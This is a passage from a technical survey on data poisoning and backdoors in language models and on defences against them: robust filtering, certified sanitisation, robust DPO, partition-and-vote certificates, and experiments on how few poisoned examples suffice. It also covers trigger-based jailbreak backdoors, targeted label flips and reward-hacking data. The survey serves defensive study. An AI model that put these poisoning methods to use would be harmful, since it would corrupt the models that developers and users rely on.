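A developer can use a trusted sample without naming the harm, but the sample has to include examples like the ones it will be used to judge. In the three-cluster example, suppose the first two clusters are both legitimate tasks and all five trusted points come from the second. The developer would then discard the first task along with the poison.

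A random trusted sample can easily miss small tasks. A sample of 1,000 examples from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data would have an 88% chance of containing none of the 290 identity prompts, and it would need about 24,000 examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Choosing some trusted examples from every task takes much less work. It also helps when an attacker has written most of the examples for one task, because a few trusted examples can then show which group to keep.

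The people who check the sample must also be able to recognise harm. They could approve a Phantom Transfer example because its text looks ordinary, or a subtly insecure program because they missed the flaw. Writing new examples for the sample avoids relying on the suspect data, but they may differ from honest contributions in style, length or difficulty. A filter that compares contributions with the sample could then reject good data because of those differences. The developer can test for this by running the filter on honest contributions from a source that the sample doesn't include.

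## From a bounded average error to a trained model's behaviour

The fourth premise is that a small remaining error means a small change in the model's behaviour. Under strict assumptions, theoretical results extend robust estimation of a mean to robust training of a model. But a model that does well on average can still misbehave on rare inputs, as a backdoored model does.

### Filtering by gradients

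A developer could use a robust estimate of the mean gradient at every training step. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, show that this works in theory. It is slow, however, because a round of filtering takes longer than a training step, and they found that few rounds removed anything. Their algorithm, SEVER, filters only after training has finished:

1. Train the model on the current examples.
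2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained parameters.
3. Run one round of the spectral filter on these gradients, with a random threshold. If it removes nothing, stop. Otherwise return to the first step.

If the loss on an example x is ½‖w − x‖², its gradient is w − x and the trained parameters w are the mean of the data. SEVER then reduces to the spectral filter for a mean. Similar reasoning applies to other losses, since bad examples can move the trained parameters far only if their gradients are large and point in similar directions.

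The guarantee concerns f(w), the average loss on the clean distribution. Suppose that at every parameter setting, the good examples' gradients have variance at most σ² in any direction, and their mean is within σ√ε of the gradient of f. Suppose also that training always ends at a point where the gradient of the training loss is at most γ. With probability at least 9/10, SEVER then returns parameters at which

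‖∇f(w)‖ ≤ γ + Cσ√ε,

where the constant C doesn't depend on the number of parameters. With σ = 1 and ε = 1%, the second term is of order 0.1.

A small gradient means only that no small change to the parameters would reduce the clean loss much. For a bowl-shaped loss, the theorem also limits how far the clean loss can be above its minimum. If the loss curves upwards by at least ξ in every direction, this gap is at most of order (εσ² + γ²)/ξ.

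Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on models with convex losses, including a spam classifier with 3% error on clean data. When 1% poisoned emails were added, the classifier's error after SEVER was at most 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other defences. With 3% added, six of 48 attacks did much more damage, because the classifier had fitted some of the poisoned emails so well that their gradients were zero, which hid them from the filter. A third round of filtering exposed these emails and reduced the error to at most 7.4%.

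Several of the assumptions fail for a large network after brief fine-tuning. Developers often stop after a few passes through the data, so γ may be larger than the term for contamination. The variance bound is also hard to justify, since a network's gradients depend on products of weights in many layers, and mixing tasks adds to their variance. Brief training helps a little, because the parameters stay near their starting point and the bound has to hold only in that region. The sample is also far too small for the proof, which uses about d/(σ²ε) examples, where d is the number of trained parameters. For seven billion parameters, with σ = 1 and ε = 1%, that is 700 billion examples, and the Amazon set has nine million. A network's loss also isn't bowl-shaped, so even if the other assumptions held, the developer would get only the bound on the gradient.

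### Guarantees for classifiers and for unknown learners

Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues proved a bound on mistakes instead of gradients in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (2025). The learner has to sort inputs into two classes after an adversary has replaced a fraction ε of its training examples. Their algorithm misclassifies at most a fraction 2ε + a of clean inputs, where a can be made arbitrarily small with enough data. In general, no algorithm can guarantee less than 2ε.

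The method approximates the correct classifier by a polynomial of low degree ℓ, with values near 1 for one class and −1 for the other. Fitting such a polynomial works well if the adversary changes only labels, because a wrong label has a limited effect on the fit. An adversary who can also change the inputs may place one so far out that the polynomial becomes enormous there. The filter prevents this by comparing the training data with a reference sample of clean inputs, which doesn't need labels:

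1. Among the polynomials whose average size on the reference sample is small, find the one with the largest average on the training data.
2. If that average is small too, stop.
3. Otherwise find a cutoff that the polynomial exceeds at least R times as often on the training data as on the reference sample. Remove the examples beyond it and repeat.

Clean examples make up at most 1/R of those removed, apart from a small allowance. Many bad examples may survive, but few can have extreme values, so together they distort the fit only about as much as wrong labels would.

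The theorem requires the clean inputs to come from a known distribution whose extreme values are rare enough not to dominate the average of any low-degree polynomial. Nobody knows of such a distribution for prompts. The required number of examples also grows roughly as d^(4ℓ+1), which is about 10¹⁸ for d = 4,096 dimensions and ℓ = 1.

Klivans and colleagues also cover datasets in which most examples are bad, but for a narrower range of classifiers. If the whole dataset is Q times as large as its clean part, and the best available classifier gets a share e of the whole dataset wrong, the error on clean inputs is at most about Qe. With Q = 3 and e = 5%, the bound is 15%. If one classifier can fit both the clean and the harmful examples, e is zero. The theorem then guarantees almost no errors on clean inputs, but the classifier may have learned everything the adversary wanted.

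Someone who filters a public dataset usually doesn't know who will train on it. Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov (2025), in *LARP*, studied the worst result among a given set of learners. In their simplest case, the learners all estimate a mean by a method of Huber's, each with its own setting h. The estimate is close to the median when h is near zero and becomes the ordinary mean when h is very large. The publisher removes equal shares of the data from both ends. For normal data with standard deviation σ, the largest squared error among the learners is then at most of order

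(ε² + 1/n)σ² + H²,

where H is the largest setting any learner uses. The first term limits how far contamination and chance can move the median, which trimming both ends equally leaves in place. The second appears because each learner's estimate lies within h of the median.

With ε = 1%, n = 10,000 and σ = 1, the first term is 0.0002, while a single learner with h = 0.5 makes the second term 0.25. Cleaning the data or collecting more of it doesn't reduce the second term. Minchev and colleagues showed that some dependence on the learners is unavoidable by constructing a case in which filtering works well for one learner but no filter can prevent another from having a large error.

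In practice, sharing a filter between models may increase error only slightly. Minchev and colleagues randomised 30% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and compared using one filter setting for all eight networks with using a separate setting for each. Sharing a setting raised the error rate by about 2% in relative terms. However, these networks differed only in how strongly training penalised large weights. Language models can differ much more, as Llama-3.1 and Qwen3-8B did when trained on the most unusual Alpaca examples.

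### Average loss and rare inputs

These theorems bound the average error over clean inputs, so the error on a small group of those inputs can be much larger. If the average error is at most 2%, the model could still be wrong on every prompt of a task that makes up 2% of its use.

A trigger can be far rarer than that. Suppose it occurs in a share q of inputs and the loss on any input is between 0 and M. A model that misbehaves on every input with the trigger then raises the average loss by at most qM. If one input in a million contains the trigger, this bound is a millionth of the maximum loss, and a test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including the trigger.

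A bound on average loss would have to be very tight to rule out such a backdoor. If M, σ and ξ all equal 1, training is perfect (γ = 0) and constant factors are ignored, SEVER's strongest guarantee limits the excess loss to ε. Ruling out the backdoor would then require ε to be below one in a million, or about nine harmful examples in the Amazon set. With 1% contamination, the bound is 10,000 times too loose.

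If the trigger is a string that nobody would type by accident, q is practically zero, and even a perfect bound wouldn't rule out a backdoor. A backdoored model that does as well as possible on clean prompts has a gradient of zero on the clean loss, so it satisfies SEVER's guarantee exactly.

### Spare capacity to memorise

The backdoor can coexist with good average performance because the model has enough capacity to learn both. For example, a classifier might compute a weighted sum of two features, with weights (w₁, w₂), and report its sign. In clean data, the first feature is 1 or −1 and determines the answer, and the second is always 0, so the weights (1, 0) and (1, −3) give the same answers. But if someone sets the second feature to 1, an input that should score 1 scores −2 under the second set of weights, which changes the answer from positive to negative.

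In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) measure this room by a model family's memorisation capacity. This capacity is the largest number of separate groups of inputs outside the clean distribution that the family can label in any way while still labelling clean inputs correctly. They prove that, in their setting, a backdoor is possible if and only if the capacity for inputs with a trigger is above zero. For linear classifiers with d features, if the clean data vary in only s directions, the capacity is at least d − s. With 4,096 features and clean data that vary in 1,000 directions, there is room for at least 3,096 separate backdoors.

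The number of poisoned examples that suffices depends on how flexible the model family is and how reliable the backdoor has to be, but not on the amount of clean data. The harmful fraction ε can therefore be arbitrarily small, provided the count is large enough. A contamination bound that shrinks with ε would get tighter as clean data was added, even though the backdoor worked as well as before. The next section covers measured counts for language models.

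The theory assumes a two-class problem, no label errors in the clean data, and a learner that fits its training data perfectly, which brief fine-tuning might not do. It also requires the backdoored classifier to agree with the correct one on clean inputs with probability 1. An attacker doesn't need such strict agreement, since hardly anyone would notice a language model that gave a wrong answer once in a million prompts.

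Spare capacity also explains why the strongest guarantee for SEVER doesn't apply to such models. In the two-feature example, changing the second weight doesn't affect the clean loss, so the loss has no curvature in that direction and ξ is zero. If clean data varied in every direction, a small excess loss would mean a small error in the parameters, which would also limit the change on inputs with a trigger. The fourth premise can therefore hold for a simple model with plenty of varied data, but a large language model almost certainly has parameter directions that barely affect the loss on its fine-tuning data.

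One remedy is to replace the average loss with one that accounts for triggers. For each training example, the learner considers every change a trigger might make without altering the correct answer, and counts the worst resulting loss. A poisoned example then conflicts with the clean ones. For example, if a marked spam email is labelled "not spam", the learner can't fit that label and also classify other spam emails correctly when it adds the same mark to them.

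Manoj and Blum proved that, with a large enough dataset, the learner can either obtain a classifier without backdoors or recognise that the data are corrupted. They also proved that under this loss, filtering out enough of the poison and learning a backdoor-free classifier are nearly equivalent problems. But the developer has to specify the possible triggers in advance. For images, these might be all small changes to the pixels. Triggers for a language model vary so much that it is hard to see how anyone could list them all.

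### Certified sanitisation

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much damage poisoning could do to particular datasets. Their defender deletes every example outside an allowed region, such as those too far from the centre of their class, and trains a classifier with a bowl-shaped loss on the rest. For parameters θ, let

U(θ) = average loss on clean data + ε · largest loss of any example in the allowed region,

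where ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. The smallest value of U over all θ is an approximate upper limit on the test loss that any attacker can cause. It is approximate because it assumes that the clean training data represent the test data well and that deleting unusual clean examples hardly changes the model.

The limit differed greatly between datasets. Even with 30% poison, the certified error was at most 7% for images of handwritten ones and sevens and at most 10% for images of dogs and fish. For film reviews, which have many features unrelated to the reviewer's opinion, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. In all these cases the filter used the true centres of the classes. When it estimated them from the poisoned data instead, 30% poison raised the error on the handwritten digits to 40%. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data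 Sanitization Defenses*, later defeated a broad range of known sanitisation methods with data optimised to evade them.

The certificates also apply only to average test loss, so a digit classifier with a certified error of 7% could still misread every digit that carried a trigger.

### Random and chosen errors in preference data

For preference data, researchers have derived losses that correct for swapped labels. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label is wrong independently with a known probability ε below one half. Let L be the DPO loss on a pair as recorded, and L′ the loss with the two responses swapped. Their corrected loss is

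[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

With ε = 10%, this is 1.125L − 0.125L′. To see why it works, let A be the loss on a pair with its correct label and B the loss with the wrong one. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε, so the expected corrected loss is

{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)A − εB] + ε[(1 − ε)B − εA]} / (1 − 2ε).

The terms with B cancel, leaving A[(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = A, so on average the developer is training on the correct labels.

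The drawback is more random variation. For a simple model whose preferences depend linearly on fixed features, and data that cover those features well, the error in the parameters is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε). Matching the accuracy of clean data takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many at ε = 10% and 25 times as many at 40%. The error still shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows, unlike the error under Huber contamination, but for neural networks the paper's bound contains a term that doesn't shrink to zero.

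Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2 to write favourable film reviews. With 40% of the labels flipped, the average score was 0.99 out of 1 with the corrected loss and 0.88 with ordinary DPO. Training on clean labels also gave 0.99.

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do much more damage with the same number of flips, for example by flipping every pair that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. If these pairs are 0.1% of the data, the corrected loss with ε = 0.1% is about 1.001L − 0.001L′. This is almost the same as ordinary DPO, so the model would learn to comply with those requests.

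The correction can even make deliberately chosen label flips more harmful. In ordinary DPO, each pair's gradient has a weight between 0 and 1, which is high when the model gives the recorded preference a low probability. The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to every weight, which is 2 when ε = 40%. A flipped label that the model gives a very low probability then has a weight of almost 3 instead of almost 1. Hölder-DPO, the loss that Fujisawa and colleagues proposed, reduces the influence of such labels instead.

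Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, study strong contamination of the labels in a preference dataset and call the random-flip model strictly weaker. They also found that tampering is harder to withstand when it happens after labels have been randomly flipped to protect annotators' privacy than when it happens before, probably because correcting for the random flips also magnifies any later tampering. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) cites error bounds of order √ε from earlier work on corrupted preference data. More data doesn't reduce a bound of this kind.

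*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* gives a guarantee against any choice of up to K flipped labels, again for a linear model. In this model, flipping a label changes the pair's gradient by a fixed vector, proportional to the difference between the two responses' features. Its length doesn't depend on which label is correct, so the developer can calculate it before training. The method removes the K pairs with the longest vectors without trying to identify the wrong labels. It also discards clean pairs, and the guarantee no longer holds if the attacker flips more than K labels.

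The proof then limits how far the trained model can be from one trained on all the data with correct labels, as the fourth premise requires, but this limit can be very loose. Suppose an attacker may flip 1,600 of 160,000 pairs, and all the vectors have length 1 and span 384 dimensions. The error in the average gradient is then at most about 0.03. The proof divides this by the smallest curvature of the loss, which is at most 1/1,536 here, so the limit on the distance between the two models' parameters is 46 or more. The resulting limit on the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' response probabilities differ, is above 1,000.

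The measured divergences were far smaller, even with 30% of the labels flipped. Trimming reduced the divergence from 0.155 under ordinary DPO to 0.018 when the flips were in the pairs with the longest vectors. It helped much less against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen target. With an added penalty for moving far from the starting parameters, the divergence was 0.130 without trimming and 0.118 with it. At lower rates of flipping, the loss of clean pairs and the effect of the penalty could outweigh the benefit of trimming.

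## Fraction, count and mixture: how much harmful data changes a model

Ten harmful examples in 1,000 and 10,000 in a million are the same harmful fraction, ε = 1%. But the theory of spare capacity suggests that a backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned examples, however much clean data surrounds them. Many experiments can't separate the effect of the number from that of the fraction, because they add poison to a dataset of fixed size, which raises both. For example, *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports an attack on reasoning models that succeeded more than 80% of the time once 2% of the training data was poisoned. Either the fraction or the number could explain that result.

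### A fixed number of poisoned examples

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of count from that of fraction by also varying the amount of clean data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one pass over 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Each poisoned example contained a harmful question followed by a three-word trigger, and an answer that complied. For each of these, they added a harmful question without the trigger, answered with a refusal. The rest of the data was harmless instructions.

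The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fitted the formula

success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k),

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The share falls from 1.7% to 0.02%. For the nine million examples of the Amazon set the formula gives 22, but that is an extrapolation, and Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same measurements.

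The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In one version, the trigger made the model answer in German. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack success rate rose above 80% once somewhere between 50 and 90 of them were poisoned. The same pattern appeared in pretraining, where 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

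The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the developer trains. With GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number from 20 to 90. The order of the data also matters. When all the poisoned examples came at the start, enough clean training afterwards almost removed the backdoor. With all of them at the end, 100 were enough to create the backdoor but 20 were not. The near-constant count therefore holds for shuffled data, which is the usual case.

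The content of the clean data can matter more than its quantity. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned the German backdoor from datasets of 10,000 examples and trained them further on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. But a developer could only write them if they knew what the backdoor did.

### Why more clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor

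A rough calculation explains the constant count. Suppose that each poisoned example's gradient has length D in the direction that creates the backdoor. Clean examples have no gradient in that direction, because none of them contains the trigger. With k poisoned examples among n, the average training step moves the parameters towards the backdoor by ηkD/n, where η is the step size. One pass through the data in batches of b examples takes n/b steps, so the total movement is

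(n/b) · ηkD/n = ηkD/b.

The size of the dataset cancels out. With 90 poisoned examples and batches of 32, a dataset of 1,000 gives 31 steps with about three poisoned examples in each. A dataset of 100,000 gives 3,125 steps, and only about one batch in 35 contains a poisoned example, but the model still meets all 90. (The calculation treats the gradients as constant during training, which they aren't.)

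If the number of harmful examples k stays fixed while the dataset size n grows, the fraction ε = k/n tends to zero but the harm does not. With 90 poisoned examples and σ = 1, the contamination term in SEVER's bound, σ√ε, falls from 0.3 for a dataset of 1,000 to 0.03 for 100,000 and 0.003 for the Amazon set, but the developer is no better protected against the backdoor. In the Guatemala experiments by Sun and colleagues, the poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the original models on three standard benchmarks. Yet ten poisoned pairs, 1% of the data, produced an average attack success rate of 38.8% across twelve models, and eleven of the twelve exceeded 70% in at least one version of the attack.

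Errors can accumulate over a training run even if every step uses a robust gradient estimate. If each step's error is at most σ√(k/n), the errors over n/b steps can add up to σ√(kn)/b, before multiplying by the step size. Using a hundred times as much clean data therefore loosens the bound for the whole run by a factor of ten, even though it tightens the bound for each step by the same factor.

For a backdoor, then, the fourth premise has to refer to a small number of remaining harmful examples, not a small fraction. If 50 poisoned examples are enough and the attacker has planted 1,000, the filter must find more than 95% of them, however large the dataset is. Adding clean data may even help the attacker, because it makes the same poisoned examples harder for a spectral filter to detect.

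### Larger models

The amount of harmful data needed to change a model also depends on the model. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. They scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose during training.

Larger models learned more from the same data in two of the three tests, compliance with harmful requests and hostility towards a politician. The estimated effect of size was 0.063 per unit of the logarithm of the parameter count for harmful requests and 0.040 for hostility. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times as large would score about 0.15 higher on harmful requests and 0.09 higher on hostility. In the third test, a backdoor that inserts vulnerable code in 2025, the estimate was also positive but could easily be due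 to chance (p = 0.13). The Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, perhaps because its smallest model was unusually easy to poison. The attack in *Thought-Transfer* also worked better on larger models.

Bowen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Larger models generally learn more from each example, and their safety training may be easier to undo. Souly and colleagues suggest that faster learning could offset any dilution from training larger models on more clean data. Either way, the same ε can cause more harm in a larger model. The evidence on small fractions is limited, since Bowen and colleagues tested no fraction below 0.5% and trained only small add-ons to the models.

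### When the share matters

The best evidence that the share of harmful data matters comes from preference data. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an annotator who adds the word "SUDO" to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful response as better, so that the trained model will comply with any harmful request containing that word. They used Anthropic's harmlessness preference data, about 42,500 pairs, and fine-tuned the model with a method that first trains a reward model.

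With 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, about 212, the reward model gave the safer response the higher score in 43% of triggered test pairs, down from 73%. But the backdoor reached the language model only when about 5% of the pairs were poisoned, or more than 2,100, both at 7 billion and at 13 billion parameters. In the second stage of training, the attacker controls neither the responses nor the scores, so the language model has to produce harmful responses to triggered prompts itself before the reward model can reinforce them.

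Rando and Tramèr concluded that the poisoning rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned prompts. When they ran the second stage twice with 3% poison, the attack worked, but less well than a single run with 5%, even though it used more poisoned prompts (about 2,550, compared with 2,130). However, the second run at 3% repeated the same prompts, and they never varied the size of the dataset. A backdoor limited to requests about murder also worked at 3%, so the threshold depends on how general the behaviour has to be.

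The amount of harmful data needed to change a model also depends on the training method and on which pairs the attacker chooses. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, used the same preference data but trained with DPO. They first trained a model on the correct labels and ranked the pairs by how strongly it favoured the better response. They then added the trigger to the top-ranked pairs and swapped their labels. GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After five passes through the data, poisoning the top-ranked 0.5% of pairs (about 212) gave a Llama 2 model a rating of 3.42. With randomly chosen pairs, it took 4% (about 1,700) to reach 3.43.

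This attack requires access to a similar model, because the most effective pairs differed between models. Mistral and Gemma had 22% of their top pairs in common, and Llama had almost none in common with either. Spectral signatures did not separate the poisoned pairs from the clean ones, even when 5% of the data was poisoned.

Clean data can also dilute harmful behaviour that has no trigger, because the clean examples train the model to behave differently on the same kinds of prompt. This may be why Draganov and colleagues could weaken Phantom Transfer by mixing in clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) compared harmful data with and without a trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, and 19% to 25% of its answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions reduced this to between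 3% and 6%, about the same as in the original model. But when the risky examples carried a system prompt describing the assistant as malicious, the same 30,000 instructions left 49% to 54% of answers misaligned under that prompt, and 3% to 5% without it.

### Homeopathic learning

In that experiment, clean data confined the harmful behaviour to prompts with the trigger. Clarke and colleagues' main finding is that clean data can also create harmful behaviour that the poisoned examples don't produce on their own. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

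Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. This produced 5,000 poisoned examples, none of which contained a German word. The same model without the instruction wrote similar lists for users with other names or no name. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model and gave them everyday prompts, such as a request for a short story.

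After training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for equally long still produced no German, so the extra training steps don't explain the difference. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data produced German at most 4% of the time. In a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, adding clean lists to 15,000 poisoned ones raised the rate from 0% to 98.7%.

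They also kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was 0% when all the lists were clean, rose to 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and fell back to 0% when all were poisoned. The exact peak is uncertain, because in a separate set of runs the rate was 36.7% when 30% were poisoned and peaked when 35% were.

The effect also occurs with misalignment. The poisoned examples were reward hacks, answers that exploit flaws in a grading criterion. Each came with a system prompt stating that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers use such "inoculation prompts" in the hope that the model will associate the bad behaviour with the prompt and avoid it elsewhere. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt.

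With 970 poisoned examples and no clean ones, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When Clarke and colleagues replaced four fifths of the poisoned examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and was 4.5% under the ordinary prompt. The dataset with 194 poisoned examples was therefore more harmful under the inoculation prompt than the one with 970. These rates come from the point in each run when misalignment was highest.

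Two other experiments suggest that the effect isn't limited to hidden signals in lists of numbers. In one, a model trained on 600 examples of giving Michael outdated bird names rarely talked like someone from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples with current names raised the share of such answers to 71.9% when the prompt mentioned Michael. In the other, a small image classifier was trained on 500 digits between 0 and 4 that had a white patch and the wrong label "7". It then labelled 9.8% of patched digits of other kinds as sevens. When the training also included 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, that share rose to 60.5%.

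The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data. In the number experiment, ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset had no effect when they replaced all the clean lists. When they replaced half, the rate of German answers fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the responses. In the misalignment experiment, Alpaca instructions raised the misalignment rate to 9.7%, and school mathematics problems did not raise it. The trigger was also necessary, since removing the names from the lists eliminated the German answers.

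### A regression model of the effect

In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) always appears with the trigger (Michael), so either could explain the German trait. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this as a small regression model.

Let the full trait have size 1, and let A and B be the parts that the model attributes to the task and to the trigger. There are n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). On average, training minimises

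n_p(1 − A − B)² + q·n_c·A² + aA² + cB².

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The second is the error on the clean ones, which show the task but not the trait. The other two terms keep the model close to its starting point. They act like extra examples without the trait, *a* of them showing the task and *c* showing the trigger. Here *a* is assumed to be much smaller than *c*, because the network represents a whole task more strongly than a name.

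At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to A and B are zero, so

n_p(1 − A − B) = (a + q·n_c)A = cB.

This gives A = cB/(a + q·n_c) and 1 − A − B = cB/n_p. Substituting the first into the second and solving for B gives the part of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger but not the task:

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. In the model, the task accounts for about 96% of the trait, and everyday questions don't involve the task. Adding 100,000 clean examples with q = 1 raises L to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76.

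| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | L | Measured rate of German answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 | at most 4% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 | 18% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 | 72% |

The close agreement is only a rough guide, because L measures the strength of the trait rather than the share of German answers, and the two constants are only illustrative. The formula reproduces the order of the results. It also contains a version of the constant-count result, because L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) however much clean data there is, and that limit depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the refusals included with the poisoned examples already supplied a contrast, which may be why more clean data made so little difference.

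Measurements of the model's internal representations also support the explanation. Instructing the original model to answer in German shifts its representations in a particular direction. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone shifted them about 14% as far in that direction for prompts with Michael and 7% as far for prompts with other names. Training on the mixture shifted them 82% as far for Michael and 4% as far for other names.

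The formula fails in several respects. With q = 1 and a fixed total, it puts the peak at 50% poison, and a peak at 30% would require q to be about 0.18. It also implies that poisoned examples alone never transmit much of the trait, yet Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 of them. The formula doesn't account for batches either. With 500 poisoned lists, the effect almost disappeared as the clean lists increased from 25,000 to 200,000, which left fewer than one poisoned list in an average batch of 128, so too much clean data can still dilute the poison. The training algorithm also matters, since plain gradient descent, without the adaptive step sizes that developers normally use, produced no German answers.

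Clarke and colleagues treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis and list other limits to their evidence. Apart from the image classifier, they tested two small language models on poisoned data they constructed themselves. Nearly all experiments trained LoRA add-ons. When they trained all of Gemma's parameters, the model learned the German backdoor but lost it again in six of nine runs. They have not tested pretraining or the full fine-tuning of larger models. They checked the effect of extra training steps only for the largest mixture, and the program that graded the 19th-century answers was lenient. Most experiments used the name Michael as the trigger, and they ran few tests of similar triggers.

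### Which assumptions fail

The constant count of harmful examples is compatible with Huber contamination and strong contamination, since the harmful fraction ε is small. But it contradicts the further assumption that harm shrinks with ε. The differences between models contradict a related assumption, that a given ε is equally dangerous to every model.

The preference experiments come closest to supporting ε as a measure of dose, but only when the poisoned pairs are chosen at random. If an attacker chooses the pairs, the errors are no longer random, and the 5% threshold provides no safety margin. The strong contamination model allows such an attacker, so a guarantee under it has to hold even when the poisoned pairs are the most damaging 0.5%.

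In homeopathic learning, adding clean examples increased the harm. This conflicts with a more basic assumption of both contamination models, which divide the data into a clean part that reflects the truth and a bad part that distorts it. Under that assumption, adding clean examples should bring an estimate closer to the truth. The effect of a poisoned example also depended on the rest of the data. In the regression model, adding one more list to 5,000 poisoned lists raises L about 570 times as much when there are 100,000 clean lists as when there are none.

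A developer who fine-tunes a model on one supplier's batch to test its safety could therefore find nothing wrong with data that would create a backdoor in the full mixture. Replacing part of a bad batch with clean examples can also backfire. In the dataset of 30,000 lists, going from all poisoned to 30% poisoned raised the rate of German answers from 0% to 58.7%. Deleting poisoned examples without replacing them is safer. In the regression model, deletion always lowers L. With 100,000 clean lists, reducing the poisoned ones from 5,000 to 400 eliminated the German answers, so a filter with 92% recall would have been enough.

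## Limiting harm without finding the harmful examples

A developer can try to neutralise harmful examples without identifying them, by training the model so that no small set of examples can change its output much. The harmful examples stay in the data. This approach doesn't depend on the third premise, that a filter can tell bad examples from good. Some versions also avoid the fourth premise, because their guarantees concern the model's output rather than the mean of some vectors.

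### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a method of this kind for classifiers:

1. Split the training data into disjoint parts, called shards. A hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns an example's content into a number, decides where each example goes.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Give each new input to all the models and return the answer with the most votes.

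The hash function must assign each example to a shard based on that example alone. If the developer instead assigned examples to shards in turn, an extra one at the start would move all the others to different shards. With the hash function, adding or removing one example changes one shard, and therefore at most one vote. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each shard and fix the random seed.

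Suppose the leading answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂. An attacker who adds or removes k examples can change at most k votes. The most damaging change moves a vote from the leader to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2. After k changes the lead is therefore at least V₁ − V₂ − 2k. If

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1,

the leader is still ahead by at least one vote. No other answer can overtake it either, since the others started with no more votes than the runner-up. This proves that no change to k or fewer training examples can alter the output, and such a proof is a certificate.

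For example, suppose 500 models give 400 votes to one answer, 60 to another and 40 to others. The lead is 340, so the condition holds for k up to 169. In the worst case, 169 changes leave the vote at 231 to 229. One more change produces a tie, and the outcome depends on the rule for breaking ties. A replaced example counts as two changes, because the attacker removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different shard. The certificate therefore covers 169 added examples but only 84 replacements.

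The developer can use this result without a clean copy of the data. If an attacker has added at most 169 examples, the clean dataset is within 169 changes of the poisoned one, so the ensemble would have given the same answer without the poison. The proof makes no assumption about how clean or harmful examples are distributed. Its bound is on the number of harmful examples rather than their share of the data, which suits backdoors because their success depends mainly on that number.

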